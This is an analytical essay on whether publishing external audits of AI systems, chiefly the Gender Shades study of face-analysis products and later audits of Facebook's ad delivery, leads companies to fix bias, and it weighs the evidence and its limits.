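# Does publishing audit findings make AI companies change? The evidence from algorithmic-auditing scholars

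## The Gender Shades audit and how its results were released

Since 2019, a group of researchers in the United States has argued that companies fix biased AI systems when outsiders test those systems, publish the results and name the companies. If the claim holds, people with no legal power over a company and no access to its code can still get it to fix a product. Joy Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji made the argument first. Buolamwini is a computer scientist who began the work as a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and founded the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against harms from AI. Raji, who was at the University of California, Berkeley by 2022, studies how outsiders can audit AI systems.

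Most of the evidence comes from three papers. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested face-analysis products that an earlier audit, Gender Shades, had found to be biased, and reported that the companies named in that audit had since cut their errors. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues, 2022), which Raji and Buolamwini co-wrote, surveyed 152 people who audit AI systems or work close to those who do. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) looked at audits in fields such as finance, environmental protection and health to see which arrangements make them work.

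Several of the researchers assessing this method also practise it. The MIT Media Lab's press kit for Gender Shades lists Raji as part of the project's team, so both researchers behind the retest had worked on the audit whose effects they were measuring. Their involvement gives little reason to doubt the error rates, which came from a fixed procedure, but more reason to be careful with their explanation of why the rates fell.

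### Audits and auditors

An algorithmic audit evaluates a specific AI system against stated expectations, to hold someone accountable for that system. Raji and colleagues distinguish audits from impact assessments, which are broader and more open-ended evaluations of how a system will affect people.

Costanza-Chock and colleagues classify audits by the auditor's relationship to the company, and the examples here are theirs. In a first-party audit, the company's own staff do the work, and the results usually stay inside the company. Amazon, for example, dropped a hiring algorithm in 2018 after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. Contractors carry out second-party audits. The researchers Wilson and Mislove, under contract to pymetrics, a firm that screens job candidates, examined its code and tested its software on deliberately biased data. A third-party auditor has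 no contract with the company. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, did this kind of audit when it analysed Northpointe's scores for predicting reoffending and showed that they wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones.

Raji and colleagues define third-party auditors differently. Following the convention in other industries, they use the term for an ostensibly independent body engaged to do the audit, such as Business for Social Responsibility, the non-profit that Facebook engaged to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar. They note that work by journalists, academics and non-profits does not normally count as auditing under this convention, which would exclude Gender Shades itself. They use "external oversight" for scrutiny by people without employment or contractual ties to the company, and they admit that usage is inconsistent.

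The definition of "third-party audit" has practical consequences. When pymetrics promoted a study as a "third-party audit", many members of the research community that had published it objected in an open letter, because the company had funded the study and its employees had co-written it. HireVue, another screening firm, put its auditor's final report behind a non-disclosure agreement. Costanza-Chock and colleagues take both episodes as evidence that auditing needs common standards and disclosure rules. The stricter definition, which covers only auditors without a contract with the company, is more useful for studying the effects of publication because these auditors don't need the company's permission to publish, as contractors may.

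Outsiders seldom see a system's code or training data, so they tend to rely on black-box audits, in which they feed the system inputs and score the outputs. In Gender Shades, the auditors posed as an ordinary software developer using the companies' online services, which other firms build into their own applications. Raji and Buolamwini call this a "carrier puppet" design, because any bias in the service carries through to the applications' users. The design limited the auditors to a customer's level of access, which matters when going further could breach a company's terms of service or the main American anti-hacking statute. This method can establish how often a system errs and for whom, but it provides only clues about why.

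### What Gender Shades tested

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) examined gender classification, in which software labels a photograph of a face "male" or "female". This differs from face recognition, which matches a face to an identity and which police forces use to look for suspects. Buolamwini and Gebru took the two labels from the companies' products and acknowledged that the labels leave out transgender people. The task appeals to auditors because errors are easy to count and random guessing gives a baseline of 50 percent accuracy.

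High overall accuracy on the test sets in use at the time could hide a large failure. In IJB-A, a benchmark that a US government agency released in 2015, about 22 of the 500 people (4.4 percent) were darker-skinned women. A classifier could get every one of them wrong and still score above 95 percent.

Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark (PPB), from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They picked countries that ranked high for the share of women in parliament and whose populations lie towards opposite ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist assigned each face a type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and Buolamwini and Gebru grouped types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. Combining skin type with gender gave four subgroups: darker-skinned women (21.3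 percent of the benchmark), darker-skinned men (25.0), lighter-skinned women (23.3) and lighter-skinned men (30.3).

In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through three companies' products. They chose Microsoft and IBM for their market share and their investment in AI. They included Face++, from the Chinese company Megvii, to check whether software developed in Asia would show a different pattern. The table gives the percentage of faces that each product misclassified.

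| Product | All faces | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

A buyer who saw only the first column would think all three products were usable. IBM's error gap, the difference in error rate between its worst-served and best-served subgroups, was 34.4 percentage points. Darker-skinned women were about a fifth of the benchmark but accounted for 61 to 72 percent of the errors, depending on the product. MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems* reports that two of the three systems had error rates of 46.5 and 46.8 percent for women with the darkest skin type, barely better than guessing.

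Photo quality cannot fully explain the differences in error rates. The European portraits tended to be sharper and more uniform in pose than the African ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru checked the South African subset, 437 people with a wide spread of skin types and portraits comparable in resolution to the European ones. In that subset, Microsoft's software misclassified 23.8 percent of darker-skinned women and nobody else, while Face++ and IBM misclassified 36.0 and 33.1 percent of darker-skinned women. Skin colour may not fully explain the differences either. Buolamwini and Gebru thought that facial shapes or styles of presenting gender that were rare in the training data could also play a part.

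The benchmark was easy because parliamentary portraits are posed, mostly well lit and taken with the sitter's cooperation. The authors expected higher error rates on everyday pictures. The Algorithmic Justice League later announced in *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* that it would stop providing the photographs, many of which now fall under European data-protection law, and would release the products' original responses instead. Researchers can use those responses to recheck the 2017 arithmetic, but they cannot get the original photographs from the group to test a newer product.

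### The release, step by step

Before publishing, the authors sent the paper privately to Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, in a version that left out the company names. They did this on 19 December 2017, according to Raji and Buolamwini. (Buolamwini's Q&A on MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades* page gives the date as 22 December.) The companies knew a public release was coming and had about seven weeks to react.

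The audited companies' names became public on 9 February 2018, when the New York Times ran a story by Lohr (2018), *Facial Recognition Is Accurate, if You're a White Guy*, with a link to the published paper. A website, a video and simple charts accompanied the launch, for people who don't read conference papers. The talk followed on 24 February at the Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency, to an audience of academics, policymakers and people from the industry.

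The newspaper story, which also ran in the Bend Bulletin as *Facial recognition technology is accurate — if you’re a white man* (2018), printed the companies' replies alongside the error rates. IBM promised to release a new version that same month and claimed an almost tenfold improvement in accuracy for women with darker skin. Microsoft said it had begun to make its software more accurate and was funding research on bias. Megvii did not reply. Buolamwini also presented IBM's own figures for its new version when she released the study, so the company was publicly credited with a fix at the same time as it was blamed for the problem.

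IBM's reply complicates the claim that publication makes companies act. In a statement reproduced on the MIT Media Lab page, the company said it had been working on the new version for nine months, which puts the start in the spring of 2017, well before the researchers sent it anything. Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM's Watson system, told MIT News that the model "isn't specifically a response to her paper". A company whose product has been criticized has good reason to say that a repair was already under way, and Puri added that IBM had taken it upon itself to address Buolamwini's questions directly, including her benchmark. Most likely, the audit steered or sped up work that IBM had already begun. IBM had received no bad press from the study before 9 February, so any changes it made by then came without that pressure, though it knew the press was coming.

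### The model from software security

The sequence copies coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), the practice in which security researchers report a software flaw to the vendor before telling the public. The *CERT Guide to CVD* sets out the principles used by the CERT Coordination Center, which has coordinated such disclosures since 1988. In the center's scheme, a researcher discovers a flaw and reports it to the vendor, an analyst validates the report and ranks its urgency, and developers prepare a remedy. The flaw is then announced publicly, and finally the remedy is installed on the systems in use.

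Raji and Buolamwini propose adapting the disclosure process for security flaws to bias. In what they call coordinated bias disclosure, auditors tell the companies privately, give them time to respond, then publish the findings with the companies' names. They reason that a biased classifier is a defective product, and that an auditor who reports the defect faces the same risks as a security researcher, since the company may turn hostile or do nothing. Advance notice makes hostility less likely. Setting a publication date that does not depend on the company's consent guards against inaction, so Megvii's failure to respond did not delay publication.

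Security researchers delay disclosure because criminals could exploit a flaw before it is patched. There is no comparable attacker when a gender classifier fails on darker-skinned women, and those women gain nothing from seven weeks of secrecy. The delay mainly helps the company, which can check the findings and prepare a response, and the auditor, who can report a promised fix along with the fault. That seems fair when the wait is short, but it would be harder to defend for a system that decides on arrests or medical treatment.

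### Why name several companies at once

Most earlier audits either tested several products without naming the vendors or named only one vendor. Raji and Buolamwini argue that both choices waste pressure an audit could create. When vendors are anonymous, the public can't press any particular company to change, so no company feels singled out. A company named alone does feel singled out, but it has no rival in the same position to worry about. When an audit names several companies, each knows that the others have seen its score, and once one fixes its product, the rest look worse for not doing the same. A ranking of well-known firms is also more likely to attract press coverage, which adds to the pressure.

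For this to work, readers have to trust the auditor. Raji and Buolamwini compare the Gender Shades team to a neutral accounting auditor, independent of the companies and their competitors. But Gebru, who did the work as a graduate student at Stanford, was employed by the time of publication at Microsoft Research, part of one of the three companies audited. She described herself as an adviser on the study.

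The theory combines two mechanisms, public pressure and rivalry between companies, that can operate separately. If public pressure drives change, a company should respond even when an auditor names it alone. If rivalry does, a company should respond mainly when a competitor has acted, and perhaps even when the public has heard nothing, provided that customers compare scores. Gender Shades cannot separate these mechanisms from each other or from the effect of the private warning, because all three companies received the same warning and were named in the same newspaper on the same day. To isolate the warning's effect, an auditor would have to warn several companies and then publish the names of only some, which nobody did here.

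## The 2018 retest: what the named companies changed

On 21 August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini ran the same parliamentary portraits through the current versions of the Microsoft, IBM and Face++ products. They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which Gender Shades had left out. They added Amazon after news broke that it was promoting face recognition to police forces, and Kairos, a small private firm, because it had responded publicly to Gender Shades.

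For each subgroup S, they divided the number of faces that a product labelled wrongly by the number that it labelled at all:

err(S) = wrong labels in S ÷ all labels in S

This formula excludes faces that the software failed to find. Suppose a product receives 100 portraits of darker-skinned women, finds a face in 80 of them and mislabels 16. The formula gives an error rate of 20 percent, although the product failed on 36 of the 100. An update that made the software skip the hardest faces would improve its score, and readers could not tell why from the error rate alone. The omission is especially awkward because Buolamwini began the project after face-tracking software failed to detect her own face.

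### How far the errors fell

The table gives the percentage of darker-skinned women that each product misclassified.

| Product | May 2017 | August 2018 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7 | 16.97 | −17.7 |
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.52 | −19.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 4.1 | −30.4 |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.37 | unknown |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.50 | unknown |

Raji and Buolamwini summarise the first three rows as a "17.7% - 30.4% reduction in error", measured in percentage points. IBM's error rate on darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 points, from 34.7 to 16.97 percent, so it eliminated about half of its mistakes on them. Microsoft eliminated 93 percent and Face++ 88 percent. The benchmark has about 270 darker-skinned women. If the software found all their faces, IBM went from roughly 94 mistakes to 46, and Microsoft from 56 to 4.

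The error gap shrank from 34.4 to 16.71 points at IBM, from 20.8 to 1.52 at Microsoft and from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++. Overall error also fell, by 5.7 to 8.3 points. The paper describes the improvement as universal across subgroups, which is slightly too strong. Its figures show Face++'s error on men rising by 0.2 points, which is one or two extra mistakes among the benchmark's roughly 700 men.

All three products still did worst on darker-skinned women. In *Facial Recognition Technology (Part 1)*, her written testimony to a US House committee, Buolamwini (2019) warned that even a difference of a few percentage points affects many people when companies use a product on millions of faces.

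### Whether publication caused the improvement

Raji and Buolamwini conclude that Gender Shades did much more to reduce disparities in the products it targeted than in those it did not. They also concede that nobody had measured the comparison companies, Amazon and Kairos, before, so they cannot say how fast those two were improving. This weakens their conclusion more than they acknowledge, because estimating the effect of naming requires subtracting the comparison companies' improvement from the named companies' improvement over the same period.

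The retest doesn't show whether Amazon's software improved between May 2017 and August 2018. If its error rate on darker-skinned women was 50 percent in 2017, no better than chance, it improved by 18.6 points, slightly more than IBM's did, without Amazon being named in a Gender Shades audit. If the error rate was already 31 percent in 2017, Amazon's software did not improve while its rivals' did.

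There is some, though weak, evidence that Amazon did not improve. In 2018, its overall error was 8.66 percent and Kairos's was 6.60 percent, both within the named companies' range from the year before. "Amazon was where their competitors were a year ago", Buolamwini said in Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019). If the whole industry had been improving quickly, Amazon should have improved too. The evidence is weak because companies with different data and engineers may have started with different error rates.

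The researchers also chose the comparison companies for reasons related to the subject, not at random, and both companies could have learned about the first audit from the news. Biometric Update's *New facial biometric bias study from Buolamwini fans flames of controversy* reports that Kairos's chief executive, Melissa Doval, said the research inspired a new algorithm the company released in October 2018. The results naming Kairos came out in January 2019, so unless it acted because it expected to be named, Kairos was responding to an audit of its competitors. This supports the view that audits influence companies, but it weakens the claim that a company has to be named before it will act. A retest a few months later might also have found a smaller difference between the named companies and the others.

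Raji and Buolamwini report that IBM released a new version after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Megvii after 190. They evidently count from the private notice on 19 December 2017, since Microsoft dated its announcement 26 June 2018, 189 days later. From 9 February 2018, when the New York Times named the companies, IBM took two weeks and the other two about four and a half months.

IBM's two-week turnaround is consistent with its own account that the work was already under way. Puri told MIT News that the new model used half a million images, balanced across types of face, and a different underlying neural network. Microsoft and Megvii had time to respond to the private notice, to the publicity or to both. Megvii's release came one day after Microsoft's. Rivalry could at most have led Megvii to hurry out a version that was nearly ready, because no company retrains and tests a classifier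 overnight.

The two measurements are also 15 months apart, and seven of those months passed before the researchers contacted any company. Any improvements the companies made in that time for ordinary commercial reasons count towards the audit's apparent effect.

Amazon's case provides limited evidence about the effect of a private warning without publication. Buolamwini emailed its chief executive, Jeff Bezos, in the summer of 2018. Biometric Update reports that the company did not respond directly and that its accuracy had not improved when she tested again a couple of months later. Amazon released a significant update in November, two months before the results naming it were published. The warning may have led to the update after a delay, or Amazon may have been planning it anyway.

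Companies could also have tuned their products to this particular test. The researchers had not yet shared the test photographs with anyone, but parliamentary portraits are public and the Gender Shades paper explained how to assemble the set. IBM assembled its own version to check its update.

The best evidence for the audit's influence comes from the companies. Microsoft presented its update as an answer to "recent concerns" that such products worked best on lighter-skinned men and worst on darker-skinned women, and linked to the Gender Shades project. Its engineers expanded and revised their training and test data, began collecting new data with a focus on skin tone, gender and age, and improved the classifier. IBM also cited the study when it announced its new version. The audit very probably shaped what Microsoft fixed and when, because general progress in computer vision would not have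 required collecting data focused on the same attributes the auditors had measured.

### Amazon's objections

Amazon, unlike IBM and Microsoft, attacked the research. Matt Wood, who managed artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), called the paper misleading in a January 2019 AWS post, *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. Rekognition is Amazon's image-analysis service.

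One of Wood's complaints was about how the audit handled confidence scores. A classifier returns each label with a score that estimates how likely the label is to be correct, and a developer can ignore answers below a chosen threshold. Raji and Buolamwini applied no threshold and took whichever label scored higher. He argued that results mean little unless the tester states the threshold, and that Amazon's looked much better at the level the company recommended.

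IBM's figures show how much a threshold can matter. On its own replica of the benchmark, IBM reported an error of 3.46 percent for darker-skinned women, against the 16.97 percent that Raji and Buolamwini measured. They found that IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was more than 99 percent confident. To see the effect, imagine 100 faces. The software is very sure about 60 of them and gets 2 wrong, and it is less sure about the other 40 and gets 15 wrong. Its error is 17 percent on all the faces and 3.3 percent above the threshold. The software is no better in the second case; the tester has merely set aside the 40 faces it found difficult. (IBM's replica may also have contained somewhat different photographs, so the threshold need not explain the whole difference.)

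The fairer number depends on what customers do with doubtful answers. Wood recommended a 99 percent threshold for police forces matching faces, but accepted that lower thresholds suit tasks such as searching a photo catalogue. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, one of Amazon's few publicly known police clients, did not follow that recommendation. It said "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold", according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. The office later said that it used the results only as leads and that officers made the decisions. Buolamwini replied to Wood that software can give wrong answers with high confidence, and that many users keep the default settings.

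Wood also objected that the researchers had tested gender classification and drawn conclusions about face recognition, which Amazon builds with different technology and training data. ITIF, a technology-policy think tank in Washington, accused journalists of the same confusion in its *Note to Press* (2019). The two tasks do differ. Buolamwini answered that anyone analysing faces should check for bias, and that police can use gender to narrow a search. In April 2019 a group of AI researchers, including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, wrote in an open letter that bias in one kind of system is cause for concern about the other. VentureBeat reported that the signatories also warned that people tend to trust automated results more than they should, which is relevant to the sheriff's assurance that a human always decides.

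Later evidence supports the researchers' concern. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) examined 189 algorithms. When they checked whether two photographs showed the same person, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. Raji and Buolamwini cite this result in the 2023 expanded version of their paper and add that a fix for one task does not necessarily carry over to another. Because results varied between algorithms, the NIST study does not show how Amazon's product performs. According to Wood, nobody could download that product to test it outside Amazon's servers.

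Finally, Wood said that the researchers had used an outdated version. After the November update, AWS ran its own test on 12,000 images, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference in accuracy. Buolamwini pointed out that some customers keep using old versions and that Amazon had disclosed too little about its images for anyone to judge them. AWS also sorted faces by ethnicity, and an ethnic group can include a wide range of skin types. Both results could still be correct, since they describe the product at different dates.

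### Fixes limited to the audited task

A test in October 2019 gives some idea of what happened next. For *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) tested products from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, a company that no earlier audit had covered, on five tasks instead of one. They used 20 photographs of each of 80 celebrities, with 20 celebrities for each combination of gender and lighter or darker skin. For age, they accepted any estimate within eight years. The table gives the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between each product's best-served and worst-served subgroup.

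| Task | Microsoft | Amazon | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.25 | 0.50 | 19.10 |
| Age | 29.47 | 29.10 | 11.21 |
| Naming the celebrity | 3.90 | 6.71 | 10.50 |
| Detecting a smile | 8.02 | 9.75 | 3.00 |
| Finding the face | 4.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Microsoft and Amazon had almost no gap on gender classification, the task for which auditors had publicly named them, but a very large one on age, where darker-skinned women again fared worst. Raji and colleagues cautiously suggest that public audits may push companies to fix only the tasks that auditors test. If so, an auditor's choice of task decides what gets fixed, and Gender Shades tested gender classification partly because it is easy to score. *Saving Face* questions whether anyone should want that task improved, because even a perfect binary classifier excludes non-binary people and can expose transgender people to harm.

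The age result has other possible explanations. Nobody measured the age gap in 2017, so it may have been shrinking too. The celebrities also differed in age, from an average of 32 for the lighter-skinned women to 41 for the darker-skinned men, and the authors acknowledge that this could account for part of the disparity. Clarifai had a smaller gap but got only 55 percent of ages right overall, compared with Microsoft's 74 percent, so the smaller gap doesn't show that its product was better. Microsoft and Amazon were both least accurate at detecting smiles on lighter-skinned men. The gender row supports the idea of narrow fixes better than the rest of the table does.

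Microsoft's gap was 1.52 points in August 2018, but these scores come from different photographs, so they do not show that it improved further. The new photographs were celebrity pictures, which circulate widely online, from a public collection that any of the companies might have trained on. A gap of 0.25 points is also equivalent to only one picture in 400. Still, Clarifai misclassified the gender of 14 percent of the same photographs, so they were not easy for every product. Microsoft's improvement on gender evidently extended beyond portraits of parliamentarians, which makes it less likely that the company simply fitted its software to the original benchmark.

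### Side effects and withdrawals

The companies attributed their improvements largely to better data, which meant more faces. In early 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a set of about a million images meant to help developers make their systems fairer. Puri told Insurance Journal that IBM's contact with Buolamwini had informed the project. IBM took the photographs from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, where users had posted them under licences that allow reuse. Raji and colleagues point out that neither those users nor the people in the pictures had agreed to their use in a face-recognition dataset. The burden falls most heavily on groups that are scarce in existing collections, because companies most need to add pictures of them.

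Some companies also became harder to audit. IBM removed its face-analysis features from its public service in September 2019, and Kairos put its product behind an expensive paywall after the retest named it. Both steps kept ordinary developers away from software with known faults, but they also kept out auditors who had relied on buying access as ordinary customers. Large clients might still have been using the products.

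The largest retreat came in June 2020, during mass protests in the United States against racism and police violence. IBM left the face-recognition market, Amazon suspended police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until Congress passed a law on the technology. Quartz's *Why IBM abandoned its facial recognition program* (2020) describes IBM's decision as a reaction to the protests but traces its origins partly to Gender Shades. The removal of the public features nine months earlier fits that account. But the audit cannot have been the immediate cause, because it had been published more than two years before and all three companies moved in the same month. Amazon was still defending its sales to police in 2019, after the retest had named it. The audit did give campaigners evidence, which Amazon shareholders cited when they asked the company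 to stop selling face recognition to law enforcement.

Amazon extended its suspension indefinitely in 2021. In June 2022 Microsoft announced it would retire the features that inferred gender, age and emotion from faces, including the classifier it had repaired four years earlier. An auditor in 2026 could not repeat the original test to check whether the repairs had lasted, because IBM and Microsoft no longer offer the products and the Algorithmic Justice League no longer provides the photographs.

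## What auditors report, and how often published audits bring change

The retest followed up one audit. To learn how companies respond to audits more generally, Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked people in the field. For *Who Audits the Auditors?*, they listed 438 people at 189 organisations whose work involved AI audits, interviewed ten leading figures and ran an anonymous online survey in September and October 2021. Of the 152 respondents, 56 had worked on an audit themselves. Many of the others were researchers or advocates.

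### Auditors who favour publication but rarely publish

In the survey, 89 percent of respondents agreed, strongly or somewhat, that companies do not act on ethical problems with AI unless they face public pressure. One company's audit lead told the interviewers that the best way to get a problem dealt with was to "have the press report on it". Cathy O'Neil, who runs the auditing consultancy ORCAA, was less confident. She said audits need leverage from regulators, lawsuits or the threat of a damaged reputation, and added that "right now, we only have reputational risk. Sometimes."

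Most respondents (82 percent) wanted the law to require disclosure of audit results. Of the respondents, 42 percent favoured releasing the full code, methods and results, and 39 percent favoured releasing only the key metrics. But when the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, only seven supplied documentation of any kind and four linked to results.

Client confidentiality explains much of this gap. "I can't demand [disclosure]", O'Neil said of her clients, because they "simply won't hire me". Her firm audited HireVue, which put the final report behind a non-disclosure agreement. An auditor who refuses such terms loses the job to a competitor who accepts them, and the public still sees no report, so auditors can all favour disclosure and still sign. Costanza-Chock and colleagues argue that a legal duty to disclose key results would stop clients from insisting on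 complete secrecy.

The count of four probably understates how often auditors publish, because linking to their own audit in an anonymous survey would reveal who they were. Sixteen of 43 auditors (37 percent) said they lacked the ability to publish a report, but the other 27 did not report that problem. Half of the third-party auditors said they always disclose their results.

Auditors also reported having little power over the companies they audit. Eighty percent had recommended changes that a company did not make. Of the 43, 65 percent had no commitment from the company to fix problems within a set time, and 53 percent could not require changes before a system went into use. This suggests that companies often ignore findings when nothing forces them to respond. But the 80 percent is a share of auditors, not of recommendations, so it would include an auditor whose clients accepted nine recommendations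 and rejected one. The researchers also don't report whether companies accepted more recommendations when auditors published them, which would be the most direct evidence of whether publication helps.

### How far to trust the survey

The 89 percent figure measures what respondents believe, and the way the researchers recruited them probably raised it. The researchers first invited everyone on their list, and 57 replied. The other 95 responses came after they advertised the survey on social media and in the newsletter of the Algorithmic Justice League, Buolamwini's organisation. Subscribers to a campaign group's newsletter are likely to believe in public pressure already. The sample was also mostly American and European, with 90 respondents from the United States and 34 from the United Kingdom and the European Union.

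The paper is inconsistent about who wants disclosure. It gives 82 percent in one place as the share of all respondents who want disclosure mandated, and in another as the share of "AI auditors" who see disclosure as necessary. If the figure covers all 152 respondents, about 125 of them supported disclosure. Only 96 respondents were not auditors, so at least 29 or so of the supporters must have been. Support among the 56 auditors could therefore be anywhere from about half to all of them.

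*Who Audits the Auditors?* also presents auditors' reputations as evidence for publishing. When asked to name the best auditors, respondents chose people who tend to publish, and everyone named more than once had published at least one audit. O'Neil came first with nine mentions, and Buolamwini, Gebru and Raji followed with six. This evidence is partly circular, because few people know about unpublished audits. Two of the admired auditors also co-wrote the survey. The result suggests that publishing did not ruin these auditors' reputations, but it doesn't show that publishing improved their work or made companies act on it.

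The answers about rejected recommendations and missing powers are stronger evidence, because they came from auditors describing their own experience.

### How typical is Gender Shades?

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024), a broader review that Raji also co-wrote, found that only a subset of audits led to the accountability their auditors wanted. It called effects such as product changes, recalls and new regulation "fairly uncommon". The review collected 341 academic papers on audits from 2018 to 2022, mostly from computing conferences, and also looked at audits by journalists, campaign groups, law firms, consultancies and government bodies.

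The researchers do not give a success rate, and they would have had difficulty calculating one from their material. Some of the 341 papers discuss auditing but do not audit anything. For the rest, the researchers relied on effects documented in the audit reports or news stories, and they acknowledge that the effects of academic work often appear only years later. A company that quietly fixed its product would look the same as one that did nothing. The researchers also counted media coverage as an effect, which makes audits look more successful at changing products than they were.

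Gender Shades is one of their main examples of success, but its fame makes it a poor guide to the usual result. Suppose outsiders publish 100 audits, each naming a company, and ten of the companies fix their products. Journalists and later papers mention those ten fixes, and people forget the other 90 audits. A reader who knows only the famous ten will think publication nearly always works, although the true rate is 10 percent. Even that rate would not measure the effect of publishing, because some of the ten companies might have fixed their products anyway.

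The choice of Gender Shades for a retest has a similar problem. All three companies it named had released new versions before Raji and Buolamwini retested their products in August 2018, so an improvement was likely. The retest measured how much these products changed, but it cannot show how companies usually respond when an auditor names them. To find that out, researchers would have to list every audit that named a company, including the obscure ones, and retest all the products after the same interval.

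Birhane and colleagues find that successful audits tend to name a specific target and say what it should do. The auditors also tend to work with the people affected and take the results to journalists, campaigners and regulators. The researchers think these choices matter more than the technical method, the timing or whether the auditor works inside the company. Academic audits often stop at measurement. Among papers that tested a product, model or algorithm, 32.5 percent of abstracts mentioned some form of "bias" and only 14 percent mentioned "accountability".

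The advice is plausible, but the researchers based it mainly on audits that had worked. If many failed audits also named a company and made specific demands, those features would not explain success. The researchers' comparison between fields has the same weakness. They conclude that journalists' audits have the greatest impact, but they studied journalism through two of its most prominent outlets, ProPublica and The Markup, and gathered academic papers in bulk. The best work of a few newsrooms would probably look impressive next to an ordinary sample from any field.

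Several of the successes they cite also involved more than publicity. The Home Office dropped an algorithm for sorting visa applications after Foxglove, a British legal non-profit, sued it. The American Civil Liberties Union won a court order that stopped an algorithm's cuts to disability benefits in Idaho. HireVue promised to stop analysing applicants' faces only after a privacy group complained to the Federal Trade Commission. In cases like these, the pressure to change may come from a court or regulator, with an audit as evidence.

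### Facebook's job and housing advertisements

Outsiders tested Facebook's advertising system repeatedly between 2016 and 2025, so we can use it to look at publicity and legal pressure over a longer period. Like Gender Shades, it is not a random choice, since a problem that persists attracts more audits. But it shows what can happen when a company promises a fix and auditors return to check.

The first findings were about targeting, where an advertiser chooses who is eligible to see an ad. In 2016 ProPublica reported that housing advertisers on Facebook could exclude African Americans, and Facebook quickly promised a system to catch illegal discrimination. A year later ProPublica's reporters could still exclude African Americans, Muslims and people interested in wheelchair ramps. In March 2019 Facebook settled a lawsuit by civil rights groups and set up a separate portal for housing, job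 and credit ads, with fewer targeting options.

Those limits left a second source of bias largely in place. After an advertiser chooses an audience, Facebook's software selects which of those people see the advertisement, a step known as delivery. It prioritises people it predicts will respond. If it predicts that men are more likely to click on an advertisement for lumber jobs, it will show the advertisement mostly to men, even when the advertiser has asked to reach everyone.

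Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, showed how strong this effect could be. They spent more than $8,500 on advertisements and gave different job advertisements the same target audience. In the most extreme cases, advertisements for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90 percent male and 72 percent white, those for supermarket cashier jobs reached an audience that was 85 percent female, and those for taxi jobs reached an audience that was 75 percent Black. The audiences for housing advertisements were also skewed.

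To find out whether the software or the users caused the skew, the researchers made stereotypically male and female pictures more than 98 percent transparent. People saw a blank white square, but a computer could still read the image. Facebook delivered the advertisements differently depending on the hidden picture, so its software was probably sorting them before users reacted. The audit thus provided evidence about the role of delivery. Facebook had earlier responded to an accusation of discrimination from the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) by saying that HUD had "no evidence" about that role.

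ProPublica tested the new portal with researchers from Northeastern University and Upturn, a non-profit, and found that ad delivery could still rely on characteristics that correlated with race or gender. This might still have been legally defensible, because American law allows some preference for people with the right qualifications, and qualified people might be unevenly split between the sexes. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) accounted for qualifications by comparing ads for jobs with similar requirements but different workforces. Domino's delivery drivers, for example, are mostly men and Instacart's mostly women. The paper found a gender skew in Facebook's delivery that qualifications could not explain, but no such skew on LinkedIn.

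The main change to ad delivery came through the courts. In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta, Facebook's owner, and announced a settlement the same day. Meta paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act but a trivial sum for the company. But the settlement also required Meta to drop a tool for finding audiences that resembled an advertiser's chosen group and to build a system, under court oversight, to reduce skew in housing advertisements. If the new system proved inadequate, the department would take the case to trial.

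### What changed under the court order

Meta launched its Variance Reduction System in January 2023. The system compares the people who see an advertisement with the audience eligible to see it, then raises or lowers bids to bring the two closer together. The settlement measures the difference as follows, adding up over all the groups:

variance = ½ × sum of |group's share of eligible audience − group's share of views|

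Shares of the eligible audience are weighted by how many advertisements people usually see. If men and women each make up half of the eligible audience but men account for 40 percent of the views, each group's share of views differs from its eligible share by 10 percentage points. The variance is half the sum of those differences, or 10 percent. Meta has to keep the variance at or below 10 percent for 91.7 percent of housing advertisements with at least 1,000 views when it is measured by gender, and for 81 percent when it is measured by estimated race.

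Guidehouse, a consultancy that Meta pays and the Justice Department has to accept, checks compliance. It mainly recalculates results from data that Meta supplies, and it does not place test advertisements. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, did place them. They ran 36 pairs of otherwise identical advertisements and declared one of each pair as housing, which switched the system on. Without it, racial variance exceeded 10 percent in all 18 pairs that tested race. With it, variance fell below 10 percent in all 18 and below 5 percent in 15. (The gender skew was small to begin with.)

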